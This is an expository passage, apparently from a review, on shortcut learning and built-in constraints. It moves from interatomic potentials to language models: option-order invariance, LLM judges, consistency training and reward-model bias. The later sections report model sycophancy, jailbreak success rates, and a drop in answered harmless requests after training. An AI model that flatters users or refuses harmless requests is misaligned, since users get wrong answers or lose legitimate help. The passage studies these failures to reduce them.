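Chemists simulate how molecules and materials move using an *interatomic potential*, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions and elements. Quantum-mechanical calculations give the same quantities far more slowly, so developers run them on a limited set of structures and train a network on the results. Developers can build several physical constraints into these networks or leave them out, so researchers can see what each one does.

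### What each constraint rules out

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, give the usual form of such a model:

$$E=\sum_i E_i,\qquad \mathbf f_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf r_i}.$$

Here $\mathbf r_i$ is the position of atom $i$, $\mathbf f_i$ is the force on it, and $E_i$ is an energy that depends only on atom $i$ and its neighbors.

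The first constraint is rotation symmetry, which rules out orientation as a cue but leaves anything that the distances between atoms reveal.

The second is locality. Each $E_i$ depends only on atoms within a certain distance, so something on the far side of the structure can't change how the model treats a chemical group. The total number of atoms can affect the energy only through the sum. The model can still use cues within that distance. Locality also excludes real long-range effects, such as the attraction between distant charges.

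The third constraint is energy conservation, which follows from calculating all the forces from one energy function. Moving the atoms along any path back to their starting positions then takes no net work, so a simulation cannot create energy. But this constraint does not remove any cues, because any smooth function of the positions can serve as the energy.

A model can be invariant, local and conservative and still be badly wrong. For example, multiplying the correct energy function by 0.8 would preserve all three properties but make every force 20 percent too small.

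One constraint also does not imply another. Suppose an atom moves in a plane, and a model predicts the force $(-y, x)$ when the atom is at $(x, y)$. The force turns with the atom's position, so the model is exactly rotation-equivariant. But the model violates energy conservation, because the force always pushes the atom counterclockwise and adds an energy of $2\pi R^2$ on each counterclockwise trip around a circle of radius $R$.

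### Forces that do not conserve energy

Some developers train networks to predict forces directly, because calculating them from the energy makes a simulation step take two to three times as much computation. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) tested the consequences on liquid water by training PET, a transformer without built-in rotation symmetry, both ways. The average force error was 24.8 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström with direct forces and 19.4 with forces calculated from the energy.

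That is a moderate loss of accuracy, but the simulations had serious errors. An isolated sample of water should stay at about the same temperature, but with forces predicted directly, it heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Simulations often run for hundreds of picoseconds. With Orb, a general-purpose potential that also predicts forces directly, the water heated up about ten times as fast.

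If forces come from one energy function, moving atom A changes the force on atom B by the same amount as moving B changes the force on A, for matching directions. The direct forces violated this rule only slightly, with a mismatch of 0.004 for PET and 0.015 for Orb on a scale from 0 to 1, but small violations add up over many thousands of steps.

A simulated thermostat can remove the extra heat, but it causes other errors. When the thermostat controlled only the total kinetic energy, Orb's hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and its oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Thermostats that acted on each atom separately could hold the right temperature, but the strongest one slowed the diffusion of water about fivefold.

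Developers can use data augmentation to teach a model rotation symmetry, but not energy conservation. They can rotate a training structure and its forces to make a new example, but no such transformation of the input corresponds to conserving energy. Bigi and colleagues instead recommend combining direct forces with energy-based forces. When they used direct forces for most steps and corrected them with energy-based forces every eighth step, the results were almost identical to those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20 percent longer than one with direct forces alone.

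The heating shows that a model with a modest error on test data can still have a serious physical fault, but it is not evidence of a shortcut. The experiments also confirm that energy conservation and rotation symmetry are separate constraints. PET conserved energy without built-in rotation symmetry, while EquiformerV2, an equivariant network that predicts forces directly, had a mismatch of 0.017.

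### Learning rotation symmetry from data

The case for unconstrained models is strongest for rotation symmetry. PET, for example, learns this symmetry through augmentation with random rotations and inversions through a point (*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, 2026).

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how quickly this works. Like Elesedy and Zaidi, they split a model's squared error into the error of the model's average over all rotations and a remainder. The remainder measures reliance on orientation, because only the input's orientation changes.

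When EScAIP, a transformer that predicts forces, was trained on 950,000 structures, the share of its squared error due to orientation fell to 0.1 percent within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, less than one pass through the data. That share later rose to 0.3 percent, mainly because the rest of the error kept shrinking. The early fall also occurred with only 500 training structures, but the orientation error then grew as training continued. Proteína, which generates protein backbones, did less well. After a million steps, orientation still accounted for about 6 percent of its error at one stage of generation.

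*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* gives larger figures for a version of PET trained on a wide range of materials. The typical error from imperfect symmetry was 10 percent of the total error for energies and 31 percent for directly predicted forces. Shen and colleagues compare squared errors, and squaring 31 percent gives about 10 percent, so reliance on orientation was still higher than in EScAIP. The network also learned the symmetry in stages. For roughly the first 20 of 2,000 passes through the data, its predicted forces barely turned when the structure turned, and then they abruptly began to turn with it.

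A learned symmetry may extend beyond the training data. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers can stay approximately invariant over ranges of transformations they were not trained on, if the transformations preserve angles, as rotations do. But Wang's ordinary networks did much worse outside their training range, so this ability evidently depends on the network and the task.

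Supporters of unconstrained models also argue that constraints can hinder learning. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, give a small example. The task is to compute $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, which stays the same if the inputs swap places. They built this symmetry into the weights of a network with two hidden units, each of which turns its input $z$ into $z+\alpha z^2$. The squared terms from the two units then have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the symmetry, although correct, leaves the network too little freedom to compute the sum exactly.

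According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error left by augmentation with random rotations falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. But Shen and colleagues note that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower to run. An unconstrained network may therefore reach a lower error for the same computing time.

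Whether symmetry is learned or built in probably matters little to whether shortcut learning moves to another cue. Either way, orientation is useless during training, so under Alavi's margin rule the network is equally free to rely on size. However, neither study of learned symmetry measured reliance on any cue other than orientation.

### Comparisons at larger scale

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* tested whether building in symmetry still helps as models grow, since large models might learn it easily on their own. It compared an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one at predicting how rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer had about half the error across training budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, with no clear trend in the gap. Measuring budgets in operations somewhat favors the equivariant model, because current hardware runs it less efficiently.

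Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a growing gap. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million structures and fitted the error to $L = F\,C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is computation. Under this formula, halving the error takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much computation.

| Network | $\gamma$ | Extra computation to halve the error |
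|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Invariant inputs, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| Equivariant, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Rotation symmetry alone cannot explain these differences. The three rotation-symmetric networks differ far more from one another than the weakest of them does from the unconstrained network. Much of the benefit seems to come from richer geometric features, which the equivariant design makes practical. Adding a penalty for asymmetric outputs to the unconstrained network did not improve its $\gamma$.

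These results do not necessarily contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that imperfect symmetry causes only a tiny share of the error. That finding, like Elesedy and Zaidi's formula, is based on comparing a trained network only with its own average over the symmetry transformations. A network that has the symmetry from the start may learn a better invariant function than that average. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results fit this explanation, since averaging the unconstrained network over rotations at test time lowered its error slightly but did not change $\gamma$.

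Both scaling studies measured error on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so a network that used a shortcut more efficiently would also score better.

### Errors on unfamiliar structures

Tests on different kinds of structures are more relevant, although a model can fail them without having used a shortcut. In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) examined four large potentials, including the equivariant MACE and EquiformerV2. Force errors were 2 to 10 times as large on structures that were more than one standard deviation from the training average in their size, the strength of their forces, or how their atoms were connected.

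Shortcuts that stopped working cannot explain all of this pattern. The researchers tested one version of MACE on its own training data, and its error still rose for structures with unusual forces because the model had not fitted these rare examples well.

The results on connections come closer to a test for shortcuts. These networks treat two atoms as connected if they are within a cutoff distance, so the connections depend partly on the developer's choice of cutoff. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan suspected that networks overfit to the patterns of connections common in training. For each test molecule, they picked a new cutoff that made its connections more typical of the training data, without changing the molecule itself. MACE's average force error on 10,000 new molecules fell from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å. The error fell much more for some molecules, but on average the connections explained only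 a small part of it.

A second method helped more. It trains a potential partly on forces from an approximate model that needs little compute, then uses the same model's forces to adjust the potential to new molecules. This lowered the error of another potential, GemNet-T, from 22.9 to 19.9. In a harder test, a related network trained on just aspirin, benzene and uracil gave stable simulations of toluene and naphthalene with the adjustment but unstable ones without it. The architecture could therefore represent usable forces for the new molecules, but ordinary training had not produced them. As with the binding-affinity model GEMS, the built-in symmetry stayed the same and the improvement came from the training.

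Deng and colleagues found a more systematic error in three general-purpose potentials. They simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature, which pushes atoms away from their resting positions, and compared the predicted forces with quantum-mechanical ones. Each potential predicted forces that were too weak in more than 90 percent of the compounds. The potentials also tended to underestimate the energy of surfaces and defects, and the energy that magnesium ions need to move through a crystal.

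Deng and colleagues call this *softening* and trace it to unrepresentative sampling. Most training structures came from calculations that move atoms toward their resting positions, where forces are small. Shortcut errors occur where a particular cue is misleading, as when the enzyme model fails on molecules whose size is a poor guide to the answer. Softening instead makes most predicted forces in a compound too weak by a similar factor. A correction based on a single extra quantum-mechanical calculation removed much of it, which would be unlikely if the model were using the wrong feature.

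The example of multiplying the energy by 0.8 shows that none of the three physical constraints could have prevented softening. Newer models have largely overcome it by other means. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that its largest models predict forces averaging 98 percent of the correct strength in such tests. Adding training structures far from rest helped, but making the models larger helped more. *MatRIS* (2026) describes a potential that remained accurate when trained on data known to cause softening, and credits the potential's architecture. Sampling therefore causes softening, but the choice of model affects how severe it is.

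### Predicting a material from its authors

Shortcuts in the strict sense are easier to find in datasets that researchers compile from published papers. Blevins and Quigley showed that a model could predict drug activity from guesses about who had made a molecule. Jablonka's *Clever Materials* (2026) applied the same idea to five tasks in materials science. For each task, one model used a material's chemical description to predict who had published it, in which journal and in what year. A second model predicted the material's properties from those guesses alone.

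In the most striking result, the task was to decide whether a perovskite, a type of solar-cell material, was among the most efficient 10 percent. The model based on publication details was right 90.0 percent of the time, and an ordinary chemical model 89.9 percent. This result is weaker than it looks, because always answering no would also be right about 90 percent of the time. The same problem affects a test of heat resistance in porous materials, where the scores were 90.1 and 92.3 percent. Jablonka compared both models with random guessing in proportion to the class sizes, which is right only about 82 percent of the time, and notes that the results depend on the choice of metric.

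A task on light-emitting molecules gives better evidence than the drug study, where predicted authorship could contain hidden chemical information. Publication details predicted the color of the emitted light less well than chemistry did, but better than always guessing the average. The error was about the same with the actual authors, journals and years as with the predicted ones. For battery capacity, publication details were no better than guessing the average.

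Jablonka's experiments show which datasets contain a usable shortcut, but not whether the chemical models rely on it. Rotation symmetry could not remove the shortcut, as with the drug data.

### Quark and gluon jets

In particle physics, Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025) compare constrained and unconstrained networks more directly in *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*. When protons collide at high energy, a quark or gluon that flies out produces a *jet*, a narrow spray of particles. They trained networks to tell quark jets from gluon jets.

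The network has a built-in constraint called *infrared and collinear safety*. Its output does not change if a jet gains a particle with almost no momentum, or if one particle splits into two that fly in the same direction. To achieve this, the network weights each particle by its share of the jet's momentum. In a plain average over a jet of 40 particles, an added particle would get a weight of 1/41, or 2.4 percent, however little momentum it has. With momentum weights, an added particle with 0.1 percent of the momentum gets a weight of about 0.1 percent.

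Two of the networks also had built-in symmetries. One was invariant to rotations around the jet's axis, and the other to both those rotations and shifts of the whole jet. The table gives the probability that each network ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet. It also describes the networks' internal activations. Konar and colleagues found the directions in which the activations varied most, then measured how much of that variation known safe quantities could explain.

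| Built-in constraints | Score on ordinary jets | Variation explained, first direction (%) | Variation explained, second direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.899 | 92 | 65 |
| Safety | 0.900 | 92 | 88 |
| Safety and rotations | 0.899 | 93 | 87 |
| Safety, rotations and shifts | 0.899 | 97 | 89 |

The scores were practically equal, but the unconstrained network had learned something different. Its second direction was partly unrelated to safe quantities, and that direction alone distinguished quarks from gluons with a score of 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.55 for the corresponding directions in the other networks.

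Konar and colleagues then added one particle to each test jet, either inside the jet or outside it, where it made the jet recoil. When the particle had 0.1 percent of the jet's momentum, the safe networks were essentially unaffected and the unconstrained network did slightly worse. At 10 percent, the unconstrained network performed close to chance, while the safe networks kept more of their accuracy.

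Konar and colleagues conclude that the unconstrained network relied on more fragile cues. The best evidence for this is the test with a particle carrying 0.1 percent of the momentum, because a safe network should not be affected by such a weak particle, but the difference in that test was small. A particle with 10 percent of the momentum substantially changes the jet, and no network had trained on jets altered in this way, so much of the collapse may come from unfamiliar inputs.

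The recoil test is also a rare, though indirect, check on whether the shortcut moved elsewhere. A network that is invariant to rotations around the axis can still use each particle's distance from the axis, which recoil changes. If blocking the angle had made the network rely more on distance, recoil should have hurt it more than the safe network without rotation symmetry, but recoil hurt it slightly less. However, the angle probably carries little information about whether a jet came from a quark or a gluon, so there may have been no shortcut to move. The two networks also differed in size and design.

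### Energy, orbits and Newton's law

Experiments that test a model's constraints separately sometimes show that the helpful one is not the one developers had in mind. *Hamiltonian neural networks* learn a single energy function for a moving system and use it to calculate the system's motion. Many researchers credited their success to energy conservation. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) separated the components and found that most of the benefit came from a simpler assumption, that forces determine acceleration. A model with only that assumption needed less computation and also worked on systems that lose energy. This is consistent with the water simulations, where the correct forces do conserve energy and small violations build up.

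*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. The model had not needed Newton's law to predict orbits well. Predicting orbits this way counts as a shortcut only if someone uses the model where the usual regularities of orbits fail, for example when another body pulls a planet off its usual path.

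*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) identifies one cause. With a long record of past positions, a transformer can work out the shape of the orbit and continue it, as Kepler did. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus takes three points to determine, so two positions are not enough to find it by geometry alone. They are enough for Newton's method, because for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

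where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. When the researchers limited the transformer to two past positions, its internal activations came to represent the gravitational force. With longer records, they represented the ellipse.

Here a built-in constraint removed an easier solution, and the network learned something closer to the physical law. The evidence comes mainly from decoding the force from the network's activations, which does not prove that the network uses it. Image networks, similarly, can encode position without relying on it. The constraint also suits only systems whose current positions and velocities can be fully observed. If an unseen planet were disturbing the orbit, a longer record of positions would contain evidence of it that a model limited to two positions would lose.

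## What follows for language models and other general-purpose systems

The right answer to a multiple-choice question does not depend on the order of the options. Few facts about text come as close to being as exact as the symmetries of molecules. Reorderings can be combined and undone, so they form a group, and a question with four options has an orbit of 4! = 24 versions. A model with this invariance built in cannot use an option's position as a shortcut. The symmetry is correct only if the options don't refer to one another, as "both of the above" does.

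Most other changes that people want a language model to ignore do not form a mathematical group. Two different sentences can have the same paraphrase, so the original cannot always be recovered from it, and a long chain of small rewordings can end with a different meaning. Some changes also affect the right answer. A model should answer a question about the lethal dose of a medicine differently for a calm pharmacology student than for someone who sounds desperate.

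The user's stated opinion can also be evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60 percent, B 20 percent, and C and D 10 percent each, and the user suggests B. If such suggestions are right 80 percent of the time, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the incorrect options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 75 percent. If they are right only 25 percent of the time, they carry no information and the model should ignore them. Invariance to the user's opinion is therefore correct only for some groups of users.

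### Models that ignore the order of options

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets each token collect information from others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two parts of the standard design make the result depend on order. Position encodings mark each token's place in the text, and the causal mask lets a token draw only on the tokens before it.

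*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes both parts. It numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting point, and it lets an option's tokens draw on the question but not on the other options. Without that restriction, the model could not distinguish the options "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because the two adjectives would have the same position number and draw on the same tokens.

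Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned ordinary and order-invariant versions of five models on four multiple-choice tests. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. In the "every order" column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all 24 orders they tried.

| Model | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, every order | Order-invariant |
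|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.5 | 64.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 77.9 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.3 | 74.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 77.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.5 | 79.1 | 84.9 |

The order-invariant version had the higher average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in 16 of 20 than a majority vote over all orders, which takes 120 runs per question when there are five options.

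The design requires further training so that the model can work with the new attention pattern, and the options cannot be labeled with letters or numbers, which would reveal an order. Egressy and Stühmer also had to test at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, rounding errors depend on the order of the additions and so reveal a little about the order of the options, much as image edges reveal position in convolutional networks.

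PINE, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. It lets documents or candidate answers attend to one another in both directions, then assigns their positions by how much attention they receive instead of by their order in the prompt. Inference takes about twice as long as usual when a model compares two answers, and about eight times as long with 20 documents.

PINE's largest reported gains are on reasoning problems where a model has to pick the better of two answers. Llama 3 70B improved from 78.9 to 87.6 percent. The 78.9 comes from a test with the answers in random order. The same model scored 87.8 percent when the better answer was always first and 80.3 percent when it was always second. A random mixture should fall between those two scores, but 78.9 is below both. Measured against their midpoint, the gain is about 3.5 points, and the same comparison on the full benchmark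 gives a gain close to zero. PINE's main benefit there is that the model's choice no longer depends on the order of the answers.

Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that an early version of PINE turned position bias into length bias. It added up the attention between documents without dividing by their length, so longer documents got higher scores. They fixed this by averaging, but testing only for position bias would have missed the problem.

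### A judge that is wrong every time

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. Suppose a judge compares a long answer with a shorter, better one by adding up the effects of quality, length and position, and prefers the long answer if the total is positive. Quality adds −0.3, length adds +0.4, and position adds +0.5 if the long answer comes first and −0.5 if it comes second.

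With the long answer first, the total is −0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = +0.6, and the judge is wrong. With the long answer second, the total is −0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the judge is right. Averaging the two orders removes the position bias and leaves +0.1, so the judge is now wrong every time. The weight on length hasn't changed, but the position bias no longer offsets it in one of the two orders. The developer also loses the disagreement between the orders, which would have been a sign that something was wrong.

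Averaging can still improve accuracy. Let $c$ be the combined contribution of quality and length. When $c$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, position decides the verdict, so the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. After averaging, it is right whenever $c$ favors the better answer. Averaging therefore lowers accuracy on these close pairs only if length outweighs quality in more than half of them.

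Before averaging the verdicts from the two orders, a developer should record how often they disagree. An order-invariant architecture gives only one verdict, so disagreement can't serve as a warning. Training with the invariance built in, as in Set-LLM, may also change how much weight the model gives to length. Egressy and Stühmer's results cover accuracy and order, and do not settle whether it does.

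### Training for consistent answers

For cues that no group describes, developers can train a model to answer the same way with and without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. In *output training*, they recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give that answer when the user also stated a preference for a wrong option. In *activation training*, they made the model's internal activations on the altered prompt match the original model's activations on the plain one, by minimizing the average of

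$$\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{altered prompt})-h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2$$

over layers $l$ and over the tokens $t$ that follow the cue.

They tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the table, resistance is the percentage of questions on which a model did not choose a wrong answer the user suggested. Accuracy is measured on questions without a suggestion.

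| Model | Resistance: before / activation / output | Accuracy: before / activation / output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 61.0 / 58.6 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 81.4 / 83.3 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 90.3 / 87.8 / 89.1 |

A model can lose accuracy when it is trained on another model's answers instead of its own. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4 percent.

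Irpan and colleagues also applied the method to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Output training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. On a test of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, it also cut the share the model answered from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. The model seems to have relied more on how a request looks. They attribute part of this drop to how they selected the training settings, and expect that adding harmless lookalikes to the training data would help.

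In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model when to trust a suggestion. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including the two above. They then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a suggestion of either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterward they followed both far less, with about the same drop for right suggestions as for wrong ones.

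This is consistent with the training objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring every suggestion. Gupta and colleagues tried targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right, but these mostly weakened the whole effect. They cite more promising work in which suggestions were right half the time and the model was rewarded for correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

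The learned invariance also depended on the position of the suggestion, which always came before the question in training. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and output training made Llama follow them more than it had originally. Training with suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, but for Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning.

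One training method rewards a model for giving the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it. The method seemed to carry over well to five other kinds of cue, such as misleading worked examples. On Gemma, though, much of its advantage came from a preference for the letter D, which the trained model chose on 54 percent of questions that contained no cue. A model that always answers D appears to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. This is close to relocating the shortcut, since the training replaced one bad basis for answering with another.

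Gupta and colleagues also found that training had weakened the signal from suggestions, but the models still used the few attention components that earlier work had shown carry it to the answer. Resetting those components to their values without the cue corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training, compared with at most 12 percent for randomly chosen components.

Consistency training also relies on the model behaving well without the cue. Gupta and colleagues describe experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

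### Telling a model to ignore a cue

Instructions take less effort than training, but the evidence that they work is poor. In *Beacon*, where models choose between a well-reasoned answer and a flattering one, an instruction against emotional framing made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate, though it did not create a new kind of error. On 75 questions, emotional errors rose from 5 to 11, and tone errors, in which the model preferred a smoother tone to better reasoning, rose from 3 to 5.

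The results for Gemma 2 27B look more like relocation. The model was instructed to penalize hedging and reward conviction, and its accuracy fell from 93.3 to 61.3 percent. Tone errors rose from 1 to 15, but hedging errors also rose, from 3 to 8, so the instruction had not removed the original bias. The models classified their own errors, which makes the categories unreliable.

A third experiment comes closer still. To push Qwen 2.5 7B toward correct judgments, the researchers added a fixed vector to its internal activations. Accuracy on 45 questions rose from 66.7 to 75.8 percent. Emotional errors fell from 7 to 2, while hedging errors rose from 4 to 7. A real shift between cues would produce this pattern, but hedging errors rose by only three, which could be chance.

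### Reward models

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers train a language model to produce answers that score well. Reward models learn from people's preferences and tend to pick up cues such as length. The standard training objective also penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point. Its ideal solution gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

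$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Under this formula, correcting one bias can increase the effect of another. Suppose the length and confidence of the starting model's answers are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and have correlation $r$. If the reward gives length a weight of $a$ and confidence a weight of $b$, training shifts average confidence by $(b + ra)/\beta$. Let $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$ and $r = -0.4$, with the correlation negative because longer answers contain more hedging. The shift is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If the developer removes the reward for length and leaves $b$ unchanged, the shift becomes 0.2, because the reward for length no longer cancels the effect of the reward for confidence. With a positive correlation, removing the reward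 for length would have reduced the shift.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in practice in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
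| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. However, the rise in confidence is small, and part of the drop in factual accuracy may have a different cause, such as shorter answers leaving the model less room to work out the facts.

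The length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy. There was some reason to expect an increase, because in a separate sample of 14,375 answers from eight models, those that endorsed a person who was in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than the others. These results don't cover formatting, so they don't show whether a length penalty makes a model use more headings and bullet points.

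Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. The usual tests score a fixed collection of answers, while the harm appears in the new answers that a language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can establish whether a correction removed the bias or shifted it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, even though the scores are identical.

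The choice of measurement can also make a correction look successful. Lamparth and colleagues found that one published method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them reward correlated more strongly with length than before the correction.

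Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for agreement have given mixed results too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes deleting the internal direction that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. On one set of questions, this reduced the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model switched from a correct judgment to one that agreed with the user from 30.5 to 17.7 percent. For another model on math problems, the rate rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

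Restricting a reward model's inputs comes closer to a built-in invariance. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that use only an answer's scores on a written list of criteria. Such a model is less able to learn a cue that the criteria don't capture, although the cue could still affect the scores if the scorer is biased, for example by rating long answers as clearer. The model can also learn the wrong weights for the criteria. One fitted model rewarded sycophancy even though its training preferences came from a model following guidelines that discourage it. The researchers then prevented this error by requiring every undesirable behavior to have a weight of zero or less.

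*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) points out that most other corrections target length alone. Both that paper and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also test their methods on sycophancy. Testing the two cues separately is an improvement, but a developer also needs to know how correcting only one affects the reward model's reliance on the other.

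### Does broad pretraining make constraints unnecessary?

Some researchers expect large models to learn the right invariances from the variety of their training data, as unconstrained models of atomic forces largely learn rotation symmetry. Several results above support this view. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order shrank from 10.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before any consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 86 percent of wrong suggestions and Gemma 2 2B 49 percent. In *One Bias After Another*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave in to users less often than a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family on all four tests.

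The biases shrank but did not disappear. Wang and colleagues found that order still affected up to about 10 percent of comparisons on average in larger models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), cites several studies in which larger models were *more* prone to shortcuts. One proposed reason is that they are better at learning patterns from the examples in a prompt, including any misleading patterns those examples share.

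Pretraining can also create the problem. Gupta and colleagues report that the components that carry a user's suggestion to the answer already exist after pretraining. This makes sense, because in ordinary text a stated opinion often predicts what comes next. Song and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages with every letter shifted by a fixed number of places. It scored at least 50 percent for the three most common shifts and below 3 percent for all the others. Despite its broad training data, it had learned the common cases but not the general rule.

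These experiments used models well behind today's best, so they cannot show how large the remaining biases are now. That uncertainty matters less for order than for molecules, because a developer can average over two orders with twice the computation and keep everything pretraining provides. It is a stronger objection to constraints on tone or opinion, where a fixed rule would sometimes be wrong and a capable model might learn the exceptions.

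### Choosing a remedy for each cue

A developer should first ask whether a cue should ever affect the answer. If it should, as with a knowledgeable user's opinion, the model needs to learn how much weight to give it, so the training data should include cases where the cue is right and cases where it is wrong. If the cue should never affect the answer, the choice of method depends on what the developer knows and can change.

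| Situation | Remedy | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known group of changes never affects the answer | Build in the invariance, or average over the group | Order of unrelated options | Another cue may now decide every answer |
| Someone can change the cue without changing the answer | Randomize the cue in training, or train for consistency | Tone of a factual question | The edit may change the answer; the model may ignore too much |
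| Nobody can edit the cue cleanly, but its relation to the label varies between recorded sources | Learn from varied environments | Length, if only some groups of raters favor it | Too few sources, or sources that differ in other ways |
| The cue misleads in the same way in every source | Collect better data | Length, if all raters favor it | Cost, and new biases in the new data |

The third remedy is the least proven, because IRM needs suitable environments and has performed poorly on benchmarks. The second can go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, shortening an answer usually removes some of its content, so length belongs in the lower half of the table even though it is easy to change.

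Cues that act together need to be treated together. In the judge example, removing only the length bias leaves totals of +0.2 and −0.8, so the judge is still right in only one of the two orders. Removing only the position bias makes it wrong in both. Removing both biases leaves −0.3, and the judge is always right. This follows from the margin rule for several shortcuts, since quality is weaker than either bias and a single remaining bias is enough to outweigh it.

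### Checking the cues that nobody targeted

After correcting one cue, a developer should repeat the same tests on the others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers a language model writes after training with the corrected reward. They also recommend doing this with at least two different starting models. Developers should also track formatting and preferred option letters. The tests should record changes in the model's score as well as in its verdicts.

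Gupta and colleagues' results suggest two more tests for cues in prompts, one with cues that point to the right answer and one with cues in places where they never appeared in training. Testers should also combine cues, since a model may correctly handle a long answer or a flattering one but fail on an answer that is both long and flattering.

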